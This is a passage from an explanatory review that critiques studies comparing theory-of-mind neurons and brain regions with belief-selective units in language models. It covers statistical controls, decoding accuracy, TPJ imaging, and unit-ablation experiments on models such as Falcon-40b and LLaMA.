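The Mann–Whitney test uses ranks, but positive correlation makes it conservative in much the same way. The two stories in a pair share their question and most of their words, so a substantial correlation is likely. The real chance level in Falcon-40b's 25th layer could be close to 5% or close to zero, so 6.3% could be barely above chance or far above it.

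Another problem is that units in the same layer rise and fall together. If the false-belief stories happen to share some irrelevant feature, hundreds of units may pass at once, so a layer can end up well above the average chance level by luck. A quick check would deal with both problems. It would randomly label one story in each pair "false belief", count the units that pass, and repeat this a few thousand times. The counts would show how many selective units to expect in the best layer when the labels mean nothing. The study doesn't report such a check and relies on shuffled stories instead.

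### What shuffling the words rules out

The researchers scrambled the words of each story, left the question intact and reran the whole analysis. Significantly fewer units passed in the large models (*p* = 0.002), but the difference was not significant in the small models (*p* = 0.16).

This is the study's best evidence that the large models' selective units are not just due to chance. A scrambled story contains the same words as the original, so a unit that simply reacts to the word "floor" should have behaved much the same for both. The selective units did not, which suggests that they depend on what the story means.

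But scrambling removes every fact in a story along with the character's belief. Three of the published pairs show why this is a problem.

| Pair | False-belief version | True-belief version | Does the real state of affairs differ? | Does the belief differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | It falls on the floor | Nobody touches it | Yes | No: Charles expects it on the counter |
| Jewellery box | Mary puts fish in it while her son isn't looking | Mary puts jewellery in it and her son sees | Yes | No: the son expects jewellery |
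| Apple | Wind blows it off the tree after Ned leaves | Ned sees the wind blow it off | No | Yes: Ned thinks it is on the tree, or on the ground |

In the wallet and jewellery pairs, the character believes the same thing in both versions, but the facts differ. A unit that responds only to something falling, or to a box containing the wrong thing, would distinguish the two versions without representing anyone's belief. Such a unit could not distinguish the versions of the apple pair, because the apple falls in both, but Ned "is unaware" in one and sees what happens in the other. A unit that responds to any statement that someone sees something would distinguish the versions in both the apple and jewellery pairs. A classifier that combined the two kinds of unit could get all three pairs right.

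A belief is true when it matches the facts, so two stories that differ in whether a belief is true must also differ in either the belief or the facts. But one could train a classifier on pairs like the wallet, where only the facts change, and test it on pairs like the apple, where only the belief changes. If the classifier still worked, that would be much better evidence that the model represents whether a belief is true. The 76 stories include both types of pair, so the researchers could have tried this without writing new ones.

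A photograph control would also have been easy to add. Schurz and colleagues list a standard one in which someone photographs an apple on a branch and wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops. The story about Ned is nearly the same and even includes a photograph. Asking where the apple is in the picture, both when the wind blows it down and when it doesn't, would have shown whether the units respond to any outdated record.

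Scrambled text is also unlike almost anything a model sees in training, and it may disturb the activations in ways unrelated to Ned or Charles. An untrained network reading the intact stories would be a useful additional comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the number of tests, found voxels that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper applies a similar analysis to BERT, a language model, with random weights. It averages the activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and tests them against an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Many summary measures of the activations appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a classifier did better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the first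 result. The classifier's result is harder to dismiss, because even random weights carry some information about the input to later layers. An untrained Falcon-40b might likewise distinguish some of the true-belief and false-belief stories.

### Decoding from whole layers

Jamali, Williams and Cai also trained classifiers on all the units of a layer at once. They used logistic regression, which gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability *p* that the story is a false-belief one. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

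*C* Σ [−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + ½‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for false-belief stories and 0 for true-belief ones, and the researchers set *C* to 1. The sum is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The last term, known as L2 regularization, penalizes large weights, which helps when a layer has thousands of units and the training set only about 57 stories.

Averaged over 100 random splits, accuracy was 81% for Falcon-40b (the best model), 75% for the large models as a group and 67% for the small ones. With scrambled stories, the average over all models fell to 55%. According to the methods section, each model's score is an average over all its layers. If so, some of Falcon-40b's layers must have scored above 81%, since the earliest ones can't have added much to the average.

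The 67% accuracy for the small models is a problem for the idea that the classifiers pick up theory of mind. The classifiers could often distinguish the two kinds of story from these models' activations, even though the models answered false-belief questions at or below chance. The classifiers were therefore using something that the models weren't using to work out where Charles would look. It might have been one of the physical differences between the stories, or information about beliefs that the models had but couldn't turn into an answer.

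The study's methods section presents decoding as a way to examine whether the selective units are causally related to performance, but decoding can't establish causation. Ablation can, and other researchers have since tried it.

If the 76 stories were independent, the 81% accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 76) ≈ 0.045 and a 95% range of about 72% to 90%. But the stories come in pairs. If the classifier tends to get both members of a pair right or both wrong, there are effectively closer to 38 observations, and the range widens to about 69% to 93%.

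Even this may be optimistic. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared accuracies estimated from small samples with accuracies on large sets of new data. For 100 samples, a calculation like the one above gives a 90% range of about ±7 percentage points, but he found errors of around 10 points in simulations and brain data. Repeating the split 100 times doesn't solve this, because every split reuses the same stories. The language-model study reports a *p*-value below 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for the difference between intact and scrambled stories. With sixteen models and 76 stories, a value that small almost certainly comes from counting repeated splits as new evidence.

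Still, 81% is clearly above both 50% and 55%, though the data can't show whether it is higher or lower than the 78% for human neurons.

The paper also compares correct and incorrect trials, as the human study did. In Falcon-40b, the selective units differed more between false and true beliefs on "correctly decoded" trials than on incorrectly decoded ones, by 0.60 standard deviations against 0.25. The researchers conclude that the units appeared to predict the model's theory-of-mind performance. But "correctly decoded" means that the classifier was right, not that the model was. The classifier's input included these same units, so it naturally did better on stories where they differed more. The drop from 72% to 56% in the human study was informative because Jamali and colleagues sorted trials by whether the patient had answered correctly. The equivalent for Falcon-40b would be to sort the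 stories by whether it preferred "counter" to "floor". The researchers had those answers but don't report the comparison.

### Neurons and units side by side

| | Neurons in the dmPFC | Units in language models | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | About 144 story-and-question combinations per patient | 76 stories in 38 pairs | Similar texts, but fewer of them and edited to equal length |
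| Elements tested | 212, wherever the electrodes found a stable signal | Every unit in every layer | No: the model figures come from the best layer |
| Threshold | 0.025 | 0.05, no correction reported | No |
| Selective for false or true beliefs | 49 of 212 (23%) | 6.3% in Falcon-40b's best layer; 3.9% on average in large models | No |
| Expected by chance | About 2.5% | At most about 5% on average, probably less | No |
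| Decoding accuracy | 78% | 81% in the best model | No: 49 selected neurons from different people against whole layers |
| Correct answers | About 80% of all questions | At best 69% on false beliefs | No: the patients' figure covers every kind of question |
| Split by right and wrong answers | 72% and 56% decoding accuracy | Not tested; split by the classifier's success instead | No |
| Outdated photographs | Decoding at chance (50%) | Not tested | Missing for models |
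| Character secretly watches the change | 77% decoding accuracy | Not tested as a separate condition | Missing for models |
| One's own imagined beliefs | Decoding at chance (49%) | Not tested | Missing for models |
| Scrambled stories | Not tested | About 55% decoding accuracy | Missing for neurons |

Jamali, Williams and Cai remark that a considerably smaller share of elements was selective in the models than in the brain. The choice of test doesn't explain the difference, since the human study also tried a rank-sum test, which is the same as the Mann–Whitney test, and found 45 selective neurons (21%). But the share that passes depends on how noisy each element is, how many stories there are, and how many elements have a real preference. Twice as many stories would produce more selective units from the same model. The pairing of the stories probably also affects the two systems differently.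 A neuron that fires once or twice per trial is so noisy that its responses to two similar stories are only weakly correlated, so an unpaired test is close to calibrated. A model's activations don't have this noise, so the correlation can be high.

The decoding figures also differ in which units they use. The 78% for neurons comes from only the 49 selective ones, chosen on the same recordings, whereas the models' figures use every unit. Choosing units on the same data used to test them can be misleading. In an early analysis for *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), the 50 most selective units in a layer of 5,120 predicted the difficulty of planning problems better than the whole layer did. When the units were instead chosen within each training set, so that the test problems had no influence on the choice, the whole layer predicted difficulty better. The 78% for neurons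 could shrink if they were chosen this way too, though nobody can say by how much without the data.

The three missing controls matter most. In the patients, they made it hard to explain the neurons' activity as a response to changes, outdated records or false beliefs in general. The corresponding tests for the models would have needed only a few dozen more stories. Without them, we can't distinguish a unit that tracks fallen wallets from one that tracks what Charles believes. A self-belief control would be harder to design, because it isn't clear what "you" refers to in a story given to a language model.

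### The case for a parallel

Jamali, Williams and Cai had reasons to write that their results offered "initial evidence of a parallel" between models and neurons. The brain and model studies used much the same stories, so the comparison doesn't depend on two laboratories' different ideas of a belief task. Both stories in a pair had the same question, and the classifier was never trained on one story and tested on the other. These precautions rule out some simple causes of a spurious result. The models had also learned from text alone, without the years of social life from which children learn about other minds, so any resemblance was a surprise in 2023.

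Their strongest argument is that selective units were more common in models that answered false-belief questions better. The pattern is real, but sixteen models are too few to establish its cause. All six large models had been through additional training on conversations, instructions or similar material, while most of the small ones had not, and four of the six were versions of LLaMA. The effects of size, extra training and model family therefore can't be separated. The steepness of the relationship is also uncertain. The researchers fitted an exponential curve with a growth rate of 6.1 ± 4.4. This implies that the share of selective units grows about 3.4 times as false-belief accuracy goes from 50% to 70%, but anything from 1.4 to 8 times lies within the stated margin. More capable models probably represent most things in a story more reliably, including where the wallet is, so one would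 expect some such pattern even if no units were specific to beliefs.

They also point out that selective units were nearly absent from the first layers and clustered in neighbouring middle and upper ones. They compare this with the brain, where areas that process raw input, such as the occipital lobe, show little activity related to theory of mind. In the models, much of the pattern follows from the design of the test. Both versions of a pair have the same question, and the vector for a word like "wallet" that enters the first layer is the same whatever story came before it, apart from any information about its position. The units' responses to the two versions can therefore hardly differ at that stage. Information from the story reaches the question's words only through the layers, whether it concerns the colour of the wallet or Charles's belief. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other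 because each layer adds a modest change to the output of the one before.

The paper's discussion goes further and describes the two systems as "adopting similar mechanism of encoding ToM information". The experiments don't support that, because they compared how many elements distinguish two sets of stories, and many different mechanisms could produce similar counts. Hu and colleagues are more careful, writing that one could potentially take the study as "suggestive evidence" that such representations emerge in a way that mirrors the brain.

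### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with dmPFC neurons on newer models. The 2023 study listed its lack of access to the activations of stronger models, such as GPT-4, as a limitation. This is now much less of an obstacle, because anyone can download much better models than Falcon-40b and read every unit's activations.

Newer models do better on behavioural tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length overview, the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, although small changes to a test can still cause errors. Steele and colleagues used short texts such as one in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. They varied the order of the events and always mentioned two colours, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour or copying the only one. Three models with 7 billion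 parameters solved this task, and two frontier models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, made no errors. In 2023, models with about 7 billion parameters were at or below chance on false beliefs. The texts are simpler than the story about Charles, but the boundary that Jamali, Williams and Cai drew at 12 billion parameters reflected the models of the time.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested a larger sample of 41 models with downloadable weights and again found a link between size and performance. According to Steele and colleagues' summary, larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know.

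Other work suggests that the 2023 accuracy figures depended partly on how the questions were phrased. Some questions stated a belief explicitly ("Ned believes that the apple is on the"), while others only implied it ("Charles will look for the wallet on the"). *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high with the implicit wording overall, although explicit wording helped models with false beliefs and hurt them with true ones. A verb like "believes" may push a model towards the answer typical of false-belief stories whether or not the character is mistaken. The unit test avoids some of this problem because both stories in a pair have the same question, but a unit could still respond to a combination of "believes" and a familiar plot.

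Researchers have also developed more specific ways to look for beliefs inside a model. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reported decoding a character's belief separately from the facts known to the reader, rather than only distinguishing true-belief stories from false-belief ones. Steele and colleagues gave models a single text containing both a belief and a conflicting fact, and changed only which one the question asked for. Because the story was the same in both conditions, its events could not account for any difference between them. They found that activity at the question selected between the belief and the fact, and they could switch the model's answer by altering that activity.

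## The temporoparietal junction network in brain imaging

The recordings of dmPFC neurons came from only 15 patients, but hundreds of healthy volunteers have read or heard false-belief stories in a scanner. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), which is further back than the dmPFC, responds most reliably in these volunteers, especially on the right side (rTPJ). Researchers have since given language models the same stories they use to find this region in people, so it matters what exactly the stories isolate.

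### Belief stories minus photograph stories

A volunteer reads or hears about a dozen stories in which someone's belief goes out of date, and as many in which a picture or map does. Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013), in *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, give an example of each. Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and while she is out her sister borrows them and puts them back under the bed. Sargent paints a river bank in 1885, and a dam later floods the area. For each voxel, the researchers estimate the response to each kind of story, subtract one from the other and divide by the standard error of the difference:

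*t* = (*β*_belief − *β*_photograph) / SE

Researchers locate the region separately in each person because its position varies slightly between brains, and averaging brains together would blur it into its neighbours. Dufour and colleagues searched a zone of 2,812 voxels where earlier group results had placed it. They accepted a voxel only if it passed a threshold of 0.001 and adjoined at least ten others that also passed. About three voxels in the zone would pass by chance, and they would rarely be next to each other. This rule is much stricter than the uncorrected 0.05 threshold that Jamali, Williams and Cai applied to model units.

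Many laboratories use a short version of this localizer that Dodell-Feder and colleagues published in 2011. It has ten stories of each kind. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, a recent study that used it, each story stayed on the screen for 10 seconds, followed by 5 seconds for a true-or-false question and 15 seconds of rest to let the slow blood-oxygen response fade. The task was designed only to locate a brain region, and *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* warns that nobody has validated it as a measure of how well someone reasons about false beliefs.

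Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), *People thinking about thinking people*, is the earliest of the 15 photograph studies that Schurz and colleagues pooled. In its first experiment, 25 adults read false-belief stories and stories about hidden physical processes such as melting or rusting. In 22 of the adults, voxels near the TPJ responded more to the belief stories. This difference appeared on both sides in 14 people, only on the left in five and only on the right in three. But the belief stories included both people and misrepresentation, while a story about rust has neither, so either could have caused the difference.

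The second experiment dealt with both. It included photograph stories, which contain a misrepresentation, and descriptions of people's clothes and hair. The TPJ responded no more to the descriptions of people than to descriptions of objects. Seven volunteers did both experiments, so Saxe and Kanwisher could locate each person's region with the first set of data and measure its response with the second. This avoids the circularity that may have raised the dmPFC neurons' decoding accuracy. The signal rose 1.6% above its resting level for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories. Volunteers took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so the belief stories were probably not harder. However, the region clearly responded to the photograph stories too.

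### Thoughts, hunger and looks

These results could reflect a response to any internal state, not only to beliefs. Saxe and Powell (2006) tested this with 12 adults in *It's the Thought That Counts*. After running the localizer, they presented three new kinds of story. The first described a person's thoughts, such as a man working out which flight his sister must be on. The second described bodily sensations, such as a woman feeling very hungry after skipping breakfast. The third described only a person's appearance.

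The table shows the change in signal for each kind of story and how often Dufour and colleagues found each region in their much larger group of 493 people.

| Region | Found by Dufour and colleagues | Looks | Bodily sensations | Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right TPJ | 94% | −0.16% | 0.09% | 0.61% |
| Left TPJ | 87% | −0.04% | 0.20% | 0.78% |
| Precuneus and posterior cingulate | 91% | −0.53% | −0.64% | −0.15% |
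| dmPFC | 68% | 0.18% | −0.19% | 0.10% |

Stories about hunger or fever had almost no effect on the rTPJ, while stories about thoughts had a large one (*t* = 4.78 for the difference, or about 1.4 standard deviations across people). The characters in the published examples of thought stories aren't mistaken about anything, so the region can respond without a false belief in the story. The precuneus is harder to interpret because its signal was below the resting level for all three kinds of story, though less so for stories about thoughts.

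The dmPFC did not respond reliably more to stories about thoughts than to the other stories. This may not conflict with what Jamali and colleagues found there, because the neurons they recorded distinguished false beliefs from true ones, while Saxe and Powell compared thoughts with sensations and appearance. Neurons with opposite preferences could also cancel each other out within a voxel. And Saxe and Powell found the dmPFC in only eight of their 12 volunteers, even after loosening the threshold, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Schurz and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex processes socially and emotionally relevant information about people in general.

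### The same map in many laboratories

In a chapter on the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), Saxe recalls that laboratories using different tasks and scanners kept finding basically the same set of regions from about the year 2000 onward. Schurz and colleagues list these regions as the medial prefrontal cortex, both TPJs, the precuneus and both temporal poles (the front tips of the temporal lobes). In a review chapter, Koster-Hale and Saxe show much the same map averaged over 63 people.

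Meta-analyses test this agreement formally. In *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) pooled 405 published peak coordinates from 34 experiments that compared beliefs with something non-mental, with 769 participants in total. They tested whether the peaks clustered more tightly than randomly scattered ones would. Schurz and colleagues pooled 25 studies with 419 participants.

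These experiments are not fully independent, because many used similar stories and Saxe is an author of at least five of the 14 publications behind the photograph studies in Schurz and colleagues' list. *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* (Chang, Armaos and colleagues, 2023) is useful because it used quite different stories. Its 37 volunteers read about people playing games with money, and had to work out either what a player wrongly believed or how much a player would earn. Activity for beliefs overlapped with activity from the classic task in the left TPJ, the dmPFC and the temporal pole. The rTPJ was not among these regions, although it was connected with them while volunteers inferred the players' beliefs.

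Dufour and colleagues' average activation map also included the hippocampus and amygdala, but this is weak evidence that either structure represents beliefs. With hundreds of volunteers, even a very small difference is detectable, and stories about people may call up more memories than stories about maps.

The study's main purpose was to compare 462 people without autism with 31 autistic adults. It found no reliable difference in the size, position or strength of the network's regions. For the strength of the rTPJ response, the data rule out a difference larger than a few tenths of a *t* unit. Yet earlier experiments had found that these autistic participants had difficulty with theory of mind when making moral judgements. Evidently, two people can have the same localizer response but differ in how they use what they know about beliefs. Similarly, finding units in a language model that respond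 to beliefs does not establish how well the model can reason about them.

### How specific is the right TPJ?

Some early imaging studies compared stories about false beliefs with stories in which people act on true beliefs. The TPJ responded strongly to both, so the researchers concluded that it wasn't specific to theory of mind. Saxe and Kanwisher reply that this doesn't follow, because readers have to consider what someone believes in both kinds of story. In their own data, stories about ordinary human actions raised the signal in the right TPJ by 0.22%, compared with 0.02% for descriptions of objects.

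The reply is right, but it complicates comparisons with neurons and units, because "belief-selective" means different things in the two literatures. The studies of neurons and units compared false beliefs with true ones, whereas the imaging localizer compares beliefs with photographs. A region that responds to every belief, true or false, could pass the localizer's test but fail the one used for neurons and units.

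When Arioli and colleagues pooled the 17 experiments that did compare false with true beliefs (323 people), the TPJ activation they found was on the left. They attribute it to "social conflict", a mismatch between what you know and what someone else thinks. They doubt that the photograph task controls for this, because its mismatch isn't with another person. If they are right, some of the localizer's response may reflect disagreement with a character rather than the representation of the character's belief. Disagreement can't explain the whole response, though. The man working out his sister's flight doesn't disagree with the reader, and stories like his produced the strongest rTPJ response in Saxe and Powell's experiment.

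One small experiment did find a difference between false and true beliefs in the rTPJ. Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, showed 15 students short films in which a ball rolls behind a screen and may leave again while an onlooker is away. The students only had to press a button to report whether the ball was there at the end, and nobody mentioned the onlooker's beliefs. The rTPJ was more active when the onlooker was wrong (*p* = 0.025), but this difference came entirely from films in which the onlooker wrongly thought the ball was behind the screen, not those in which the onlooker wrongly thought it was gone. Perhaps people automatically track only beliefs that something is present, or perhaps they don't track someone else's belief when they have a strong competing one of their own. Both explanations are tentative, because the study had only 15 participants and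 its *p*-values were close to 0.05.

Schurz and colleagues describe an experiment with false-sign stories, a control missing from the dmPFC recordings. The left TPJ responded as strongly to stories about a misleading signpost as to stories about a mistaken person, and more weakly to stories about an outdated photograph. The right TPJ did not respond to signs in this way. The left TPJ may therefore process any conflict between two versions of the present, whether or not a mind is involved. Schurz and colleagues also drew support from 14 studies of visual perspective taking, in which people judge how a scene looks from another position. Activity in those studies overlapped with false-belief activity in the left but not the right dorsal TPJ.

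The best-known objection to specificity comes from research on attention. When a flash appears on one side of a screen and the target then appears on the other, the viewer has to redirect attention, and a region at or near the rTPJ becomes active. A false-belief story might similarly make the reader shift attention from where the jar is to where Tom left it. The photograph story requires the same shift, so the subtraction should remove most of this effect. *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) answers the objection more directly, reporting that attention and theory of mind engage different parts of the rTPJ. Group averages can easily merge adjacent regions, since a voxel is three or four millimetres across and analysts usually smooth the data over several more. Distinct regions can still overlap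 at the edges.

A similar worry is that the brain activity during false-belief questions comes from resisting the temptation to give the real location. Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006), in *Reading minds versus following rules*, report that theory of mind and this kind of executive control can be told apart in the brain.

On balance, the rTPJ appears to respond much more strongly to descriptions of people's thoughts than to other information about them or to other kinds of misrepresentation. This response may not be exclusive to thoughts, since the region also responds to photographs.

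### Patterns instead of averages

Even a perfectly specific region could respond equally to every belief. Its average activity would then show that someone is thinking about Tom's belief, but not which belief it is. Researchers use pattern analysis to look for that detail in the activity of individual voxels. Suppose four voxels in the rTPJ have the values (3, 1, 3, 1) when Tom saw where the jar was and (1, 3, 1, 3) when a friend told him. The average is 2 both times, but a classifier could easily distinguish the patterns. Researchers can then test which properties of a belief change the pattern.

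The largest recent study of this kind, *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* (Açıl, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2026), compared thinking about oneself with thinking about others. It combined data from 390 people in 11 groups, including adolescents and patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In the main task, volunteers judged how well a word such as "honest" described themselves or another person, or counted its syllables.

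The researchers trained separate classifiers for each of ten regions. The classifiers could distinguish judging people from counting syllables in all ten, including three in the cerebellum and one in a frontal area involved in movement. They could also distinguish self from other in only six: the two TPJs, the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and two areas in the temporal lobes. So a region can be active whenever people think about minds but contain no detectable information about whose mind it is.

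They also trained "signatures" that combine many regions. Each signature has a weight *w* for every voxel, and a person's score is the sum of the weights times the voxel values *x*:

score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

The training group had only 21 people. The test was to pick which of two brain images from a new person belonged to a given task. Across 211 new people, the signature for thinking about oneself was correct 82% of the time, and the signature for thinking about someone else was correct 77% of the time. A third signature, which distinguished either kind of thinking from counting syllables, was correct 98% of the time.

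Judging character and counting syllables are very different activities, so the 98% result is impressive mainly because it held up in seven new groups. A harder test used pictures of faces and hands, much like the task Cao and colleagues gave to epilepsy patients. The general signature distinguished questions about hidden states ("Is the person proud?") from questions about visible facts in 98% of 59 people. But in another group it also made the equivalent distinction for pictures without people 88% of the time, so it seems to respond partly to inference of any kind. The signature for thinking about others also did not respond when volunteers saw feedback about their romantic partner.

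None of these tasks involved a false belief, but they provide evidence that the brain treats self and other differently, and they included far more people than any electrode study could. The separation was weaker in people with schizophrenia and grew with age among the adolescents. Jamali and colleagues found similar evidence when their classifier's accuracy fell to chance on patients' own imagined beliefs.

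### Damage and stimulation

Imaging can't show that a region is needed for reasoning about mental states. Saxe writes in *Theory of mind neural basis* that studies of brain damage and of transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the tissue beneath it, point to the same network as imaging. The tumour operations in which a current applied to the TPJ made patients misjudge mental states are consistent with this finding.

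Arioli and colleagues cite studies in which stimulating the TPJ changed how people handled conflicts between themselves and others, but did not change measures of how they represented another person's actions or mental states. This supports their account of the TPJ better than Saxe's. A failure to disrupt an ability is weak evidence, though, because the coil may miss a region whose position varies from person to person, and other regions may compensate for a brief disturbance. For now, the evidence that the rTPJ is active during belief reasoning is much stronger than the evidence that belief reasoning depends on it.

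### A network apart from language

Evidence from brain disorders suggests that the network is separate from the brain's language system, even though nearly all the experiments so far used written or spoken stories. Paunov, Blank and Fedorenko (2019), in *Functionally distinct language and Theory of Mind networks are synchronized at rest*, note that people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still think about other people's mental states. Many autistic people have intact basic language but difficulty with social reasoning.

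Imaging seemed to contradict this for a while, because language regions also respond more to belief stories than to photograph stories. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence of Theory of Mind Reasoning in the Human Language Network*, confirmed the effect in 151 people, in all five of the core left-hemisphere language regions they examined. They then asked whether the two sets of stories differ as pieces of language. One measure was surprisal, which is high when a word is unexpected:

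surprisal = −log *P*(word | the words before it)

Another difference was the distance between words that belong together grammatically. Once Shain and colleagues accounted for such differences, the effect shrank by 84%. The remaining effect could reflect a small contribution by the language regions to theory of mind, or incomplete corrections. Responses to a film without words support the second explanation. The language regions responded no more to scenes in which a character wrongly believes that a companion has abandoned him than to scenes of physical events.

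*Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* measured how similarly each brain region's activity rose and fell across 43 people as they listened to stories and dialogues, watched silent films, and heard an explanatory text with little about minds in it. The theory-of-mind network tracked material rich in mental states, whether or not it used words, but tracked the explanatory text only weakly.

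Language and theory-of-mind areas are less clearly separated on the right side of the brain. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 studies, cites earlier evidence that maps for theory of mind and for word meaning overlap around the right TPJ. It is unclear whether they overlap because understanding minds requires processing word meaning or because many of the texts in language experiments are about people. Shain and colleagues found that the right-hemisphere counterparts of the language regions respond to social scenes, but not more strongly when those scenes involve beliefs.

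If the language and theory-of-mind networks are separate, information from a story about Tom has to pass from one to the other. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the language system builds only a shallow meaning and "exports" it to regions that model minds, places or physical objects. Language regions respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence, so they don't appear to check whether a sentence makes sense in the real world. The proposal is best supported for theory of mind. The network that includes the rTPJ responds to the part of a passage about mental states, even when people aren't asked a question afterwards. Its activity also partly rises and falls with that of the language regions during a story. Casto and colleagues call this synchrony indirect evidence, and it can't show which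 way the information flows. No one knows whether the language system sends information specifically to the rTPJ or to every region that might use it.

The separation matters for language models because all the models in the 2023 comparison learned from text. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and surprisal is calculated from these probabilities, so the model's units could easily distinguish belief stories from photograph stories for the same linguistic reasons as the human language regions. In people, a silent film can reveal whether a response to language has been mistaken for a response to beliefs. Careful matching of the stories is even more important for a text-only model, which can't be tested with a film.

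A model might also resemble the brain's language regions rather than the regions involved in reasoning about beliefs. Casto and colleagues compare early models such as GPT-2 to the language system alone, in that both are fluent but have a shallow grasp of meaning. If that comparison is right, we could learn little about beliefs from a close match between a model and the language regions, because those regions don't seem to be responsible for reasoning about them. But Casto and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, without anyone designing them that way. Such a model could have its own counterpart to the rTPJ.

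## Finding and disabling theory-of-mind units in models

If a language model has a counterpart to the rTPJ, researchers might be able to find it with the same stories they use to locate the region in people. They can then disable the units they have found and see which abilities the model loses.

### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Run a set of belief stories and a set of control stories through the model, and record every unit's value for each story.
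2. For each unit, calculate how reliably its values differ between the two sets.
3. Rank the units by this measure and keep the top 1%.
4. Set those units to zero and test the model on new questions about beliefs.
5. Do the same with an equal number of other units, either random ones or the least selective ones, and compare the losses.

The usual measure in step 2 is Welch's *t*-statistic,

*t* = (*x̄*_B − *x̄*_C) / √(*s*²_B/*n*_B + *s*²_C/*n*_C)

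where *x̄* is a unit's average value over the belief (B) or control (C) stories, *s*² is the variance of those values and *n* is the number of stories. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units, so step 3 keeps 1,310 of them.

Step 3 always selects some units, even in a model that has none for beliefs, because unlike the human localizer it has no fixed threshold. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of units with no preference would have a *t* above 2.55 by chance, enough to fill the list. Evidence that the units matter therefore has to come from the ablation.

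The units count as a counterpart of the theory-of-mind network only if disabling them meets two conditions. It must hurt performance on belief tasks more than disabling the same number of other units does, since removing any 1,310 units may do some harm. It must also hurt performance on belief tasks more than on other tasks, because a model that can no longer read will fail questions about Tom's jar along with everything else.

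The least selective units are an imperfect control because setting some of them to zero could do a lot of damage. For example, a unit with a value of about 9 for every story has a *t* near zero, but later layers may depend on that value.

### Clear for language, mixed for beliefs

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to 18 models, using ten in each experiment. They first looked for language units by contrasting 240 sentences with 240 strings of made-up words. Removing the top 1% of units lowered the models' average score on three language benchmarks by 28.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for random units. In the least affected model, GPT2-XL, the losses were 13.0 and 2.2 points. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with random units removed, but without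 the language units it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The language units also predicted activity in the brain's language regions better than random units did, at least when the researchers used few units.

This satisfies the first condition very well. The second is harder to satisfy for language, because a model that can't understand its input can't do any task posed in words.

To find theory-of-mind units, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the short localizer from human imaging, with ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories, and averaged each unit's values over all the tokens. They then tested ten models on 620 questions from ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object while another character is present or absent. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's choice was the one it gave the higher probability. The table shows the percentage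 of correct answers.

| Model | False beliefs: intact | Without belief units | Without random units | True beliefs: intact | Without belief units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 75 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 | 64 | 70 | 66 | 62 | 68 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 79 | 63 | 73 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 64 | 49 | 60 | 68 | 70 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82 | 77 | 47 | 59 | 57 | 60 |
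| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 94 | 92 | 42 | 45 | 47 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 51 | 18 | 18 | 86 | 98 | 97 |
| Falcon-7B | 50 | 50 | 53 | 46 | 46 | 48 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24 | 21 | 32 | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10 | 10 | 17 | 93 | 92 | 86 |

Before any units were disabled, five models scored above chance on both kinds of question. In four of them, disabling the belief units lowered scores on false-belief questions by 5 to 12 points more than disabling random units did. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, disabling random units lowered scores far more. AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialized units for social reasoning in four models and describe the results as inconsistent across models.

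The pattern is even weaker when the true-belief columns are considered. In these stories, the right answer is the object's old location if the character's belief is false and its new location if the belief is true. An ablation that makes a model favour the new location will lower its false-belief score and raise its true-belief score. After either ablation, for example, Phi-3.5-Mini named the new location nearly every time, much as a three-year-old would. Averaging the two scores largely removes this effect. Ablating the belief units lowered that average more than ablating random ones did by 6 points in Mistral-7B, 4 in Gemma and 3 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but it lowered the average no further in LLaMA-2-13B.

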